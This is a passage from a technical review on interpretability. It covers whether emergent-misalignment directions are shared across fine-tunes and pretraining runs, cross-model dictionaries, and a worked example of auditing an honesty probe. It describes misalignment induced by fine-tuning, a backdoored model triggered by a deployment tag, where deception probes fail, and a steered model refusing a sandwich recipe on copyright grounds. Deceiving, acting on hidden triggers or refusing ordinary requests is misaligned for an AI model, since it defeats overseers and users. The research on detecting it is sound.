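For example, removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing one model's misalignment direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%. These reductions are stronger evidence of a shared direction than the cosines alone.

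### Insecure code gives a different direction

In all three advice datasets, someone asks for advice and gets a bad answer, so the directions could match because of this shared format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by adding datasets in other formats. One was the original insecure code dataset. Another taught a model unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it also causes some misalignment. They also rewrote the medical and taste datasets as code, so that a question about music became a request for a function that returns the model's favourite kind. The table gives the cosine similarity between directions, averaged over all layers.

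| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

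Changing only the format of the medical advice lowered the similarity to 0.46, so these directions partly represent the format of the training data. But 0.46 is far above chance, so the two medical directions also share much that doesn't depend on format.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from an Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Before this, the model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in the model itself lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. An auditor who removes a direction found in a different fine-tune could therefore make a model more misaligned.

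Removing a nearly perpendicular direction *u* can have a large effect because it changes an activation's component along *v* by −(*h*·*u*)(*u*·*v*), which can be large when *h*·*u* is large. If *h*·*u* is 20 and the cosine *u*·*v* is −0.04, the component along *v* rises by 0.8. A direction that carries a lot of activity can therefore disturb a model even if it has little to do with misalignment. The increase seen in the experiment shows that the two directions aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that the insecure-code direction has an opposite meaning in the medical model, because the experiment included no random direction carrying the same amount of activity.

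The format of the data also affected how misaligned the models became. Code versions of a dataset produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than advice versions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the training data and the test prompts. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset). This figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each combination. But the relationship held in many layers, and it was almost absent for answers from the models before fine-tuning (−0.07).

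### Convergence from a single checkpoint

Nadaf points out that every model in Soligo's comparison began as the same released checkpoint. The fine-tuning runs were independent in their data and settings, but what converged was "a set of updates to a common starting point". So even where the directions agree, this is little evidence about whether two separate pretraining runs would produce the same concept. The shared checkpoint also allowed Soligo's team to compare raw directions without first fitting a map between the models' coordinates.

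Nadaf's own experiments suggest what the shared starting point contributes. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the same Qwen model identical answers to read under two descriptions of their writer, one dangerously reckless and one careful. Only the description changed, so any difference in activations had to come from it. Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace for each domain (medicine, finance, sport and code).

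The overlap between two such subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 if they coincide and about 0.0008 if they are random. The four domains had an average overlap of 0.513. Medicine and code overlapped least, at 0.479, which is still high. This seems to conflict with the near-zero cosine that Li and colleagues found between medical advice and insecure code, but the different methods may explain the discrepancy. Holding the text fixed cancels out the difference between code and prose, whereas a direction computed after fine-tuning on code can include a tendency to write code. The model may represent reckless programmers and reckless doctors similarly, even though training on their work changes it in different ways.

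Nadaf also tested whether this subspace matters for behaviour:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% |
| The same, with the subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the subspace added to the activations | up to 45.4% |

The structure that bad advice draws on therefore seems to exist before fine-tuning, which may be why separate fine-tunes converge. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on. The subspace may be needed to portray any bad character, in which case it isn't specific to broad misalignment. Removing it from an already misaligned model as it generated text eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so either such a model has other ways to express misalignment,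 or removing the subspace after training is less effective.

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that already had instruction training, so either pretraining or that later stage could have created it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, provide some evidence for pretraining. They took a misalignment direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that shared pretraining can be enough for a misalignment direction to work in both models. It doesn't show that a second pretraining run would produce a matching direction.

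### Shared attention heads and shared function

Models with similar misalignment directions could still produce them through different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those components in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they transferred the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the copy's misalignment direction. They then ranked the 368 heads they tested.

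Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were drawn at random, all three would share about 0.001 heads on average. But the copies started with identical heads, some of which may already have been better placed than others to affect this direction, so the overlap is much less surprising than it would be under random selection.

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affect behaviour by replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. They compared this with doing the same to random heads from the same layers.

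| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, though less in the medical copy. Even so, a head in the same position could do different work in each copy. To check, the researchers moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another and measured how much the second copy preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. They calculated:

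recovery = (preference with the other copy's heads − preference with the original heads) ÷ (preference with its own heads − preference with the original heads)

A recovery of 1 means that the other copy's heads have the same effect as the copy's own. The financial copy had an average preference of 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical copy's. These averages give a recovery of 0.070 ÷ 0.120, or about 0.58, and averaging the ratio over individual prompts gives 0.59. Recovery in the other five transfers ranged from 0.83 to 1.19.

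Haseeb and Tahir conclude that the heads are partly interchangeable, which seems right. The ratios are imprecise because the test used only nine prompts, and they may favour the medical copy's style because that copy wrote all the answers being compared. All three runs used the same seed, so the study gives no evidence about other seeds. Heads in separately pretrained models have no corresponding positions to compare.

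### Variation between fine-tuning runs

Repeating the same fine-tuning with a new seed can change how misaligned a model becomes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. They scored alignment out of 10. Five models had a significant gap between the insecure and secure versions with at least one seed:

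| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap. Only the first two models had significant gaps with both seeds, so Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect as far from universal. But that count makes the seeds look more inconsistent than they are. A gap of 0.99 wasn't significant for one model while a gap of 1.00 was for another, and every gap in the table has the same sign. When fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. The researchers measured only behaviour, so two seeds with different gaps could still share a direction for misalignment and differ in how far they moved along it.

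The fine-tuning method can matter more than the seed. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with both low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction of limited complexity, while full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. With LoRA, the model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time with one seed and 3.4% on average with four others, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. The cosine between the change in activations and the misalignment direction was 0.17 for the simplest LoRA correction and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. With a second, independently built direction, every run that started from the instruction-tuned model had a negative cosine, but full fine-tuning still had the lowest. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from LoRA, so some of it might not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

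Other training choices made less difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned. With more than 200 test questions, no run improved on another by more than about 2 to 5 points out of 100 without a higher training loss. They also found that a model's activations for a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. The starting model therefore partly determines which questions get harmful answers. The dataset also matters, because the same model showed different patterns of scores after training on different datasets.

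Superficial properties of the data can also create differences between runs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe advice seemed to make the model immune to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the immunity disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Nadaf notes that they had written the safe answers themselves, so the problem doesn't undermine earlier demonstrations of misalignment. Still, someone comparing two runs could mistake an effect of answer length for a difference in alignment.

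### Testing separately pretrained models

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compared models without a common starting point. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on insecure code and computed a misalignment direction for each. Syed measured misalignment by counting how many of 115 non-coding prompts produced code or references to insecure programming. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this count by 21 to 51. Syed then fitted linear maps between the models and used them to subtract directions from other families. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the count, by 13 to 46.

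Random directions of the same length as the mapped ones worked about as well, so this result doesn't establish that the directions transferred. In the three families that received these transfers, random directions had almost no effect when they were only as long as the model's own direction. The mapped directions were therefore probably much longer, and subtracting anything of that length may disrupt the habit of writing code. In addition, Syed's measure detects unwanted code, which is very different from a willingness to do harm. The families may still share a direction for misalignment. The maps may have been poor, because 115 prompts are too few to determine a map between activations with over a thousand numbers.

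Fine-tunes of one model converge in large part because they start from the same weights. They inherit the same coordinates and attention heads, and probably a representation of reckless writers that the model already had. But fine-tuning the same weights on insecure code and on medical advice can still produce nearly perpendicular directions. If models from different pretraining runs were also fine-tuned on different data, the effects of that data would be easy to mistake for differences between the pretraining runs.

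To separate the two, researchers could take several pretraining runs that differ only in seed, fine-tune each on several harmful datasets, and repeat every fine-tuning with more than one seed. Four comparisons would then be possible:

| Pretraining seed | Harmful dataset | What agreement would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The noise ceiling, from fine-tuning seeds alone |
| Same | Different | Convergence of the kind Soligo's team found |
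| Different | Same | Whether pretraining runs share the direction for one dataset |
| Different | Different | Whether they share a more general direction |

The comparisons in the last two rows require a map between pretraining runs. This map must be fitted on text that includes harmful conduct but excludes the answers used to define the directions. Researchers should also test whether removing a mapped direction reduces misalignment more than removing a random direction with as much activity.

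Testing the hypothesis also requires a low-level comparison, which none of these studies includes. Researchers could fine-tune the same pretrained models on answers about several unrelated subjects, each containing a semicolon, and analyse the resulting semicolon directions in the same way. If changing the pretraining seed lowered agreement between directions much more for misalignment than for semicolons, after correction for noise, that would be direct evidence that the abstract concept varies more between runs.

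Bad advice would be better training data than code for this experiment because it causes misalignment more reliably. Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of a larger set of prompts. Most public models with several pretraining seeds are smaller, so the first step would be to check whether bad advice makes them broadly misaligned.

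## Interpreting many models when concepts are not shared

An auditor who receives a new model usually doesn't know how closely its concepts match those of the previous one, and can't pretrain it again to find out. The auditor can use several strategies to handle this uncertainty, which differ in how much labelled data and compute they need. Each can fail without an obvious sign.

### Finding the concept again in each model

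The most cautious strategy is to assume that no concept representation carries over between models and to build a new probe or concept vector in each one from a standard set of examples. Neuroscientists do much the same when they use a functional localiser to find a brain region separately in each person. Reusing the same examples, such as Scherbakov and colleagues' stories, reduces the work. But when a concept depends on a model's own beliefs, the auditor has to label each model's answers separately, because models know different things and the same false answer can be a lie from one and a mistake from another.

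Brain research shows a benefit and a weakness of this strategy. Li and colleagues looked for 116 brain regions separately in each of 677 people, then used the connections between regions to predict fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Predictions correlated with test scores at 0.303 when they used each person's own regions and at 0.207 when they used regions from a standard atlas. However, the method found only 92 of the 116 regions in everyone. It may have missed the others, which tended to be small, or some people may lack them. Similarly, when a probe fails to find a concept, the model may lack the concept or the auditor may have chosen the wrong layer.

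A standard method can also suit some models better than others. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found that using the difference between average activations to classify true and false statements was less accurate than using a trained probe in Llama-2-7B, but about as accurate in the 13B and 70B versions. Someone who used only this method would have underestimated how clearly the smallest model represents truth.

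### Carrying probes across with a map

An auditor with many probes for model A may prefer to translate them all into model B's coordinates with a single linear map, which can be fitted without labels. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model.

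The same paper also transferred steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. These vectors change the language of a reply, and after transfer they had either nearly their full effect or almost none, depending on the language. A good average can therefore hide complete failures, and testing a few transferred probes doesn't establish that the rest work.

A map also transfers a probe's mistakes. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on Qwen detected deception in two other models, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. In a separate test, a probe trained on English lies detected lies in four other languages with an AUROC of 1.000, even after the experimenters padded the honest prompts to the same length as the prompts for lies. But the prompts may differ in more than length. If the probe partly detects an instruction to lie, it could transfer perfectly and still miss a model that lies without being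 told to.

A transferred tool therefore needs to be tested on new inputs, including with interventions. In a steering experiment that included transferred vectors, Sadeghi and Becker split the questions into two halves and steered on each half with directions computed from the other, so that no question influenced the direction applied to it. They also steered with a random direction for comparison.

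### One dictionary for several models

Separately trained dictionaries are hard to match, so some researchers train one dictionary on several models at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives the same reason for using a joint dictionary to compare checkpoints of a single model. The models process the same inputs, and each dictionary entry has a separate direction in each model. The main methods differ in their training objectives.

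Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic introduced one such method, the crosscoder. As Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe it, a crosscoder reads both models' activations and calculates one strength *f*ᵢ for each entry *i*. It then reconstructs each model's activation from that model's own directions, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. Training minimises

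error in A + error in B + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖)

The last term penalises using many entries, and *λ* sets its weight. If an entry helps to reconstruct only A, training can shrink its direction in B to zero, so the lengths of the two directions suggest which model uses the entry. Lindsey and colleagues used a million entries to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, and found four to five thousand specific to each model, most with no obvious meaning. The shared entries nearly always pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed how the model used an existing concept.

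Universal sparse autoencoders reward sharing more directly. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on three image models. Each training step picks one model at random, converts its activations into a sparse list of strengths *Z*, and uses that list to reconstruct the activations of every model:

minimise Σⱼ ‖*A*ⱼ − *ZD*ⱼ‖

Here *A*ⱼ contains model *j*'s activations and *D*ⱼ contains its directions. An entry is most useful when information in one model's activations helps reconstruct the others'. Training 6,144 entries took about three days on one graphics processor. Over 1,000 of them fired about equally often in all three models. These shared entries ranged from colours and curves to the faces of animals in a group, so the models shared more than low-level features.

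*SharedSAE* adds the error from reconstructing each model's activations with its own entry strengths to the error from reconstructing them with another model's. All four language models must use the same 128 dictionary entries for each stretch of text. The method chooses these entries by scaling each model's strengths to a common size, summing them and keeping the entries with the largest totals. In half of the training steps, it uses only one model's strengths to choose, so that the dictionary also works on a single model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs.

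The experimenters added new models to the existing dictionary by freezing it and training only the parts that translate each model's activations into and out of it. This explained 97% as much variance as a dedicated SAE for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different kind of architecture, and 101% as much for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer. An auditor can therefore reuse the descriptions of existing entries. But only 10.6% of the automatic descriptions met the standard for clarity, which limits how much work this saves. Separate SAEs did no better.

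The evidence for a shared causal role is also weaker. A score for how each labelled entry affects a model's output correlated at only 0.48 between models. When the experimenters searched for entries representing 13 families of concepts, most candidates failed because they didn't respond in all four models or because they tracked a related topic instead. The successful ones included entries for positive and negative evaluation. The models may still have the other concepts, since a dictionary can omit or split a concept that every model has.

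### Whether a shared dictionary hides differences

Forcing models to share entries can hide a concept that only one of them has. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) explains why this happens even in crosscoders, which allow exclusive entries. Suppose, for example, that for each model that uses it, an entry reduces the error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty. An entry shared by two models then has a net benefit of 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, and an exclusive one only 3. When there are too few entries for every concept, training favours the shared ones. An exclusive entry has to fire more often to be worth keeping, so it tends to combine unrelated concepts. In a comparison of a base model and a fine-tuned one, exclusive entries fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

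To reduce this competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared concepts and gave them a weaker penalty. They tested this method on a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive entries were related to this behaviour.

SharedSAE's selection method could also hide exclusive concepts, because it ranks entries by their total scaled strength across models. An entry with a strength of 0.3 in one model and 0 in the other three totals 0.3, so it ranks below an entry with a strength of 0.1 in all four, which totals 0.4. The training steps in which entries are selected using one model alone should partly offset this.

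Universal sparse autoencoders still learn some concepts specific to one model. Thasarathan and colleagues found entries that fired only for DinoV2, an image model, and responded to converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and other geometric cues. These are closer to low-level features than to abstract concepts, so the models didn't differ only in their abstract concepts. Depending on the image model, 23% to 38% of the joint entries had a counterpart in a separately trained SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They infer that joint training yields concepts that separate training misses. But two SAEs trained separately on the same model also differ, and without measuring that difference it isn't clear how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

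Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and label shared concepts as exclusive to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the sparsity penalty. A shared entry with strength *f* and directions of length 1 in both models adds 2*f* to the penalty. Two exclusive entries that represent the same concept, one in each model, add *f* + *f*, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. The penalty can also shrink a direction to zero in one model merely because the concept is weaker there.

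To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues tested how well an entry's direction in the chat model could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiplier *β* that minimises

Σₓ ‖*β* *f*(*x*) *d*_chat − *h*_base(*x*)‖²

and divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. The check compares raw directions, so it suits fine-tunes of one model but would require a map between separately pretrained ones.

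With the original penalty, 3,176 of the crosscoder's entries appeared exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but most failed more detailed versions of this test. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of texts, largely fixed the problem. The researchers then took a matched set of 3,176 BatchTopK entries, added the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a reply, this closed 50% of the gap with the chat model's own predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half. Over full replies, however, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as its entries did. A concept peculiar to one model may therefore be missing from the dictionary.

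In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some entries for each model and kept those entries from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations. On artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found an entry for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with each entry had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

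As a further check, they mapped each exclusive direction into the other model with a separately fitted linear map and had a language model rate how similar the steering effects were. Both political entries got the highest score for exclusivity. But a poor map would probably produce the same score, since many of Huang and colleagues' harmfulness vectors failed to transfer until the map was fitted on relevant text.

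Entries reserved for one model also end up representing something even when the models barely differ, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of theirs didn't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would be a useful control, since every exclusive entry would then be a false positive. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that an exclusive entry doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama, for example, may understand agreement with the Chinese Communist Party without having a direction that matches Qwen's.

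Fine-tunes of one model allow a simpler method. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary trained before the model was fine-tuned, then fine-tune the dictionary too and track how each entry changes. Separately pretrained models have no earlier dictionary in common, so this method can't be used on them.

### Claims about subspaces and relations

Groups of features may still match across models when individual features don't. An auditor could then make a weaker claim, that model B represents honesty somewhere within a small subspace mapped from model A, perhaps one that covers factual truth, sincerity, evasion and role-play. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) takes a related approach to deception. It builds on the view that language models infer what kind of agent wrote a text, including the agent's intentions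 and beliefs.

Limiting the search to a subspace reduces the number of labelled examples that B requires. In the earlier model of sampling noise, two concept vectors built from 30 pairs each had a cosine similarity of only 0.25, because noise from all 4,096 dimensions added up. If the noise is spread evenly, a ten-dimensional subspace contains only 10/4,096 of it, and the similarity within that subspace rises to 0.99. If all the noise lies in 100 dimensions that include those ten, the similarity is 0.77. Both figures assume that the subspace contains the whole honesty direction. If the subspace contains only part of that direction, the vector will be stable but incomplete.

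A larger subspace is more likely to contain the direction, but saying that it does is less informative, because a random subspace with 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions would contain, on average, half of the direction's squared length.

Claims about relations between concepts don't require a map between models. For example, a researcher might find that deception is closer to evasion than to honest error in every model tested. This would help researchers decide whether one model can stand in for others in their research, but an auditor couldn't use it to determine whether a particular answer is dishonest.

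### Studying several runs

Researchers can also repeat the analysis on several runs and report how much the results vary. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five versions of their Llama–Qwen dictionary, three with different seeds and two with fewer reserved entries. All five contained the entry for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and four contained the one for American exceptionalism. Each of the narrower entries, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. All five versions used the same language models, so this spread measures the reliability of the dictionary rather than variation between models.

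Finding a concept in a few runs provides little assurance that another run will have it. If a concept appears in all *n* independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another run will lack it is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 63% for three runs and 26% for ten, and reaching 5% takes 59 runs. Few developers could afford to pretrain even ten large models for this purpose, though they could use smaller ones.

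Three seeds of SharedSAE explained the same amount of variance to within 0.003 for every model. This doesn't establish that the same concepts recurred, because retrained SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different dictionary entries.

It also helps to report each source of variation separately. Suppose a probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.01 across samples of examples, 0.02 across fine-tuning runs and 0.08 across pretraining runs. An auditor could reuse the probe after routine fine-tuning but would need to test it thoroughly after each new pretraining run.

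### Learning from the differences that remain

Differences between models that remain after alignment can be informative, as they are between brains. The differences between brains that remain after hyperalignment are reliable, which Haxby and colleagues attribute mostly to fine detail. Feilong and colleagues found that fine-grained connections recorded during tasks accounted for nearly twice as much of the variance in general intelligence as average connections between whole regions did.

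Differences that alignment removes can also matter. Li and colleagues predicted fluid intelligence from the size and position of people's brain regions almost as well as from their connections, and combining the two raised the correlation from 0.303 to 0.347. They therefore advise against treating size and position as mere nuisances. A linear map between two networks could likewise stretch a weak harm direction in one model to match a strong one in the other. The mapped probe would work, but the auditor would no longer see that one model represents harm more weakly, a difference that might affect how readily that model refuses.

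Crosscoders look for differences by assigning them to exclusive entries. A more direct method is to predict B's activations from A's and study the errors. After fitting a map *M* and a constant *c*, a researcher calculates

*r*(*x*) = *h*_B(*x*) − *M h*_A(*x*) − *c*

for each new text *x*. Texts with large errors show where B contains information that the map can't predict from A. The same kinds of text should stand out in a second sample.

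Suppose the map fails to explain 20% of the variance in B's activations on ordinary text but 45% in conversations about medicine, in both samples (again, invented figures). B may have learned something about medicine, or the texts used to fit the map may have included few such conversations. Adding more of them and refitting the map would help distinguish these explanations. If the error stays high, the researcher can train an SAE on *r*(*x*) or examine the texts with the largest errors.

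### Auditing an honesty probe

Suppose an auditor has a good honesty probe for model A and wants to use it on model B, which comes from a separate pretraining run. All the numbers in this example are invented. The auditor first tests B's knowledge with neutral questions, then puts it in situations that encourage misleading answers. An answer counts as dishonest if it contradicts B's answer to the neutral question. This gives 1,200 labelled answers. The auditor uses 800 to build B's own probe and keeps the other 400, half of them dishonest, for testing. The auditor also fits a map between the models on ordinary text that includes none of these answers.

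The auditor first checks how reliable B's probe is. Two probes built from separate halves of the 800 answers give scores that correlate at 0.80 on the test answers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a probe built from all 800 has a reliability of 0.89. A's probe has a reliability of 0.92, so the highest correlation to expect between their scores is √(0.89 × 0.92), or about 0.90. The auditor also confirms that B's probe works on negated statements, where many truth probes fail. If the probes from the two halves had correlated at only 0.2, the auditor would have needed to collect more examples before a comparison with A could mean much.

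To compare geometry, the auditor next uses the same stories in both models to build vectors for honesty and 39 other concepts, such as evasion, politeness and sarcasm. Honesty's similarities to the other 39 correlate at 0.91 between A and B. The correlation is 0.95 between two samples of stories within B, and averages 0.30 when honesty in A is compared with other concepts in B. Honesty therefore relates to the other concepts in nearly the same way in both models. This is encouraging but not decisive, because a few broad dimensions, such as good versus bad, could account for much of the match.

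The third step is to test the mapped probe against B's own on the 400 test answers:

| Probe | AUROC | Dishonest answers caught when 1% of honest ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| B's own | 0.93 | 41% |
| A's, mapped into B | 0.88 | 25% |
| A's, without a map | 0.52 | 1% |

The mapped probe keeps 88% (0.38 ÷ 0.43) of the above-chance AUROC, but it catches far fewer lies at a threshold strict enough for monitoring. With 200 honest answers, the 1% threshold depends on two of them, so the auditor would need many more honest answers to measure the last column precisely. The mapped probe's scores correlate with those of B's own probe at 0.74, or 0.82 (0.74 ÷ 0.90) after correction for noise.

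The causal test uses concept vectors instead of probes. Without steering, B misleads in 30% of a new set of situations. Steering towards honesty lowers this to 12% with B's own vector, 16% with the vector mapped from A and 29% with a random vector of the same length. The mapped vector's 14-point reduction is therefore 78% of the 18-point reduction from B's own vector. The auditor also checks that B still answers neutral questions correctly, because a model that refuses to answer anything would never mislead.

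Finally, the auditor repeats the comparison for a low-level control, the presence of a semicolon, with the same number of examples and the same map. Corrected agreement is 0.97, compared with 0.82 for honesty. If both had been 0.82, a generally poor map would have been the likely cause. Because only honesty is low, the auditor refits the map after adding unlabelled conversations in which people might be lying. Agreement for honesty rises to 0.87, so a third of the gap came from the map. The rest could reflect a difference in how the models represent honesty, but one concept and one control aren't enough to show that abstract concepts vary more in general.

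The auditor should monitor B with its own probe, which already exists and catches more lies. The mapped probe can serve as a second opinion, with a person reading the answers on which the two disagree. In this case the map saved no labelling, because the test itself required labelled answers from B. Mapping is more worthwhile when labelled answers are too scarce to train a probe but sufficient to test one. Other results would call for other strategies:

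| Result | Strategy |
|---|---|
| B's own probe is unreliable | Collect more or better examples before comparing models |
| The mapped probe and vector work about as well as B's own | Use the map, and retest after further training |
| The low-level control also transfers badly | Refit the map on more varied text |
| The control transfers well but honesty doesn't, even after refitting | Find honesty afresh in B |
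| Single directions fail, but a mapped subspace contains B's honesty direction | Train a probe within that subspace |
| The mapped probe works but steering with the mapped vector doesn't | Use the probe for detection only, and make no claim about causes |
| Results change between runs | Report the spread, and test each run separately |
| The map leaves large, repeatable errors | Search for concepts specific to B with a dictionary that has reserved entries |

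Mapping probes from model A to model B cannot reveal a concept that B has and A lacks, even if every probe transfers perfectly. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a dictionary entry in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. An auditor who had only mapped probes from the DeepSeek model would have had no reason to look for it. To find such concepts, an auditor has to search B itself, using B's own dictionary, the errors left by a map, or tests of B's behaviour.
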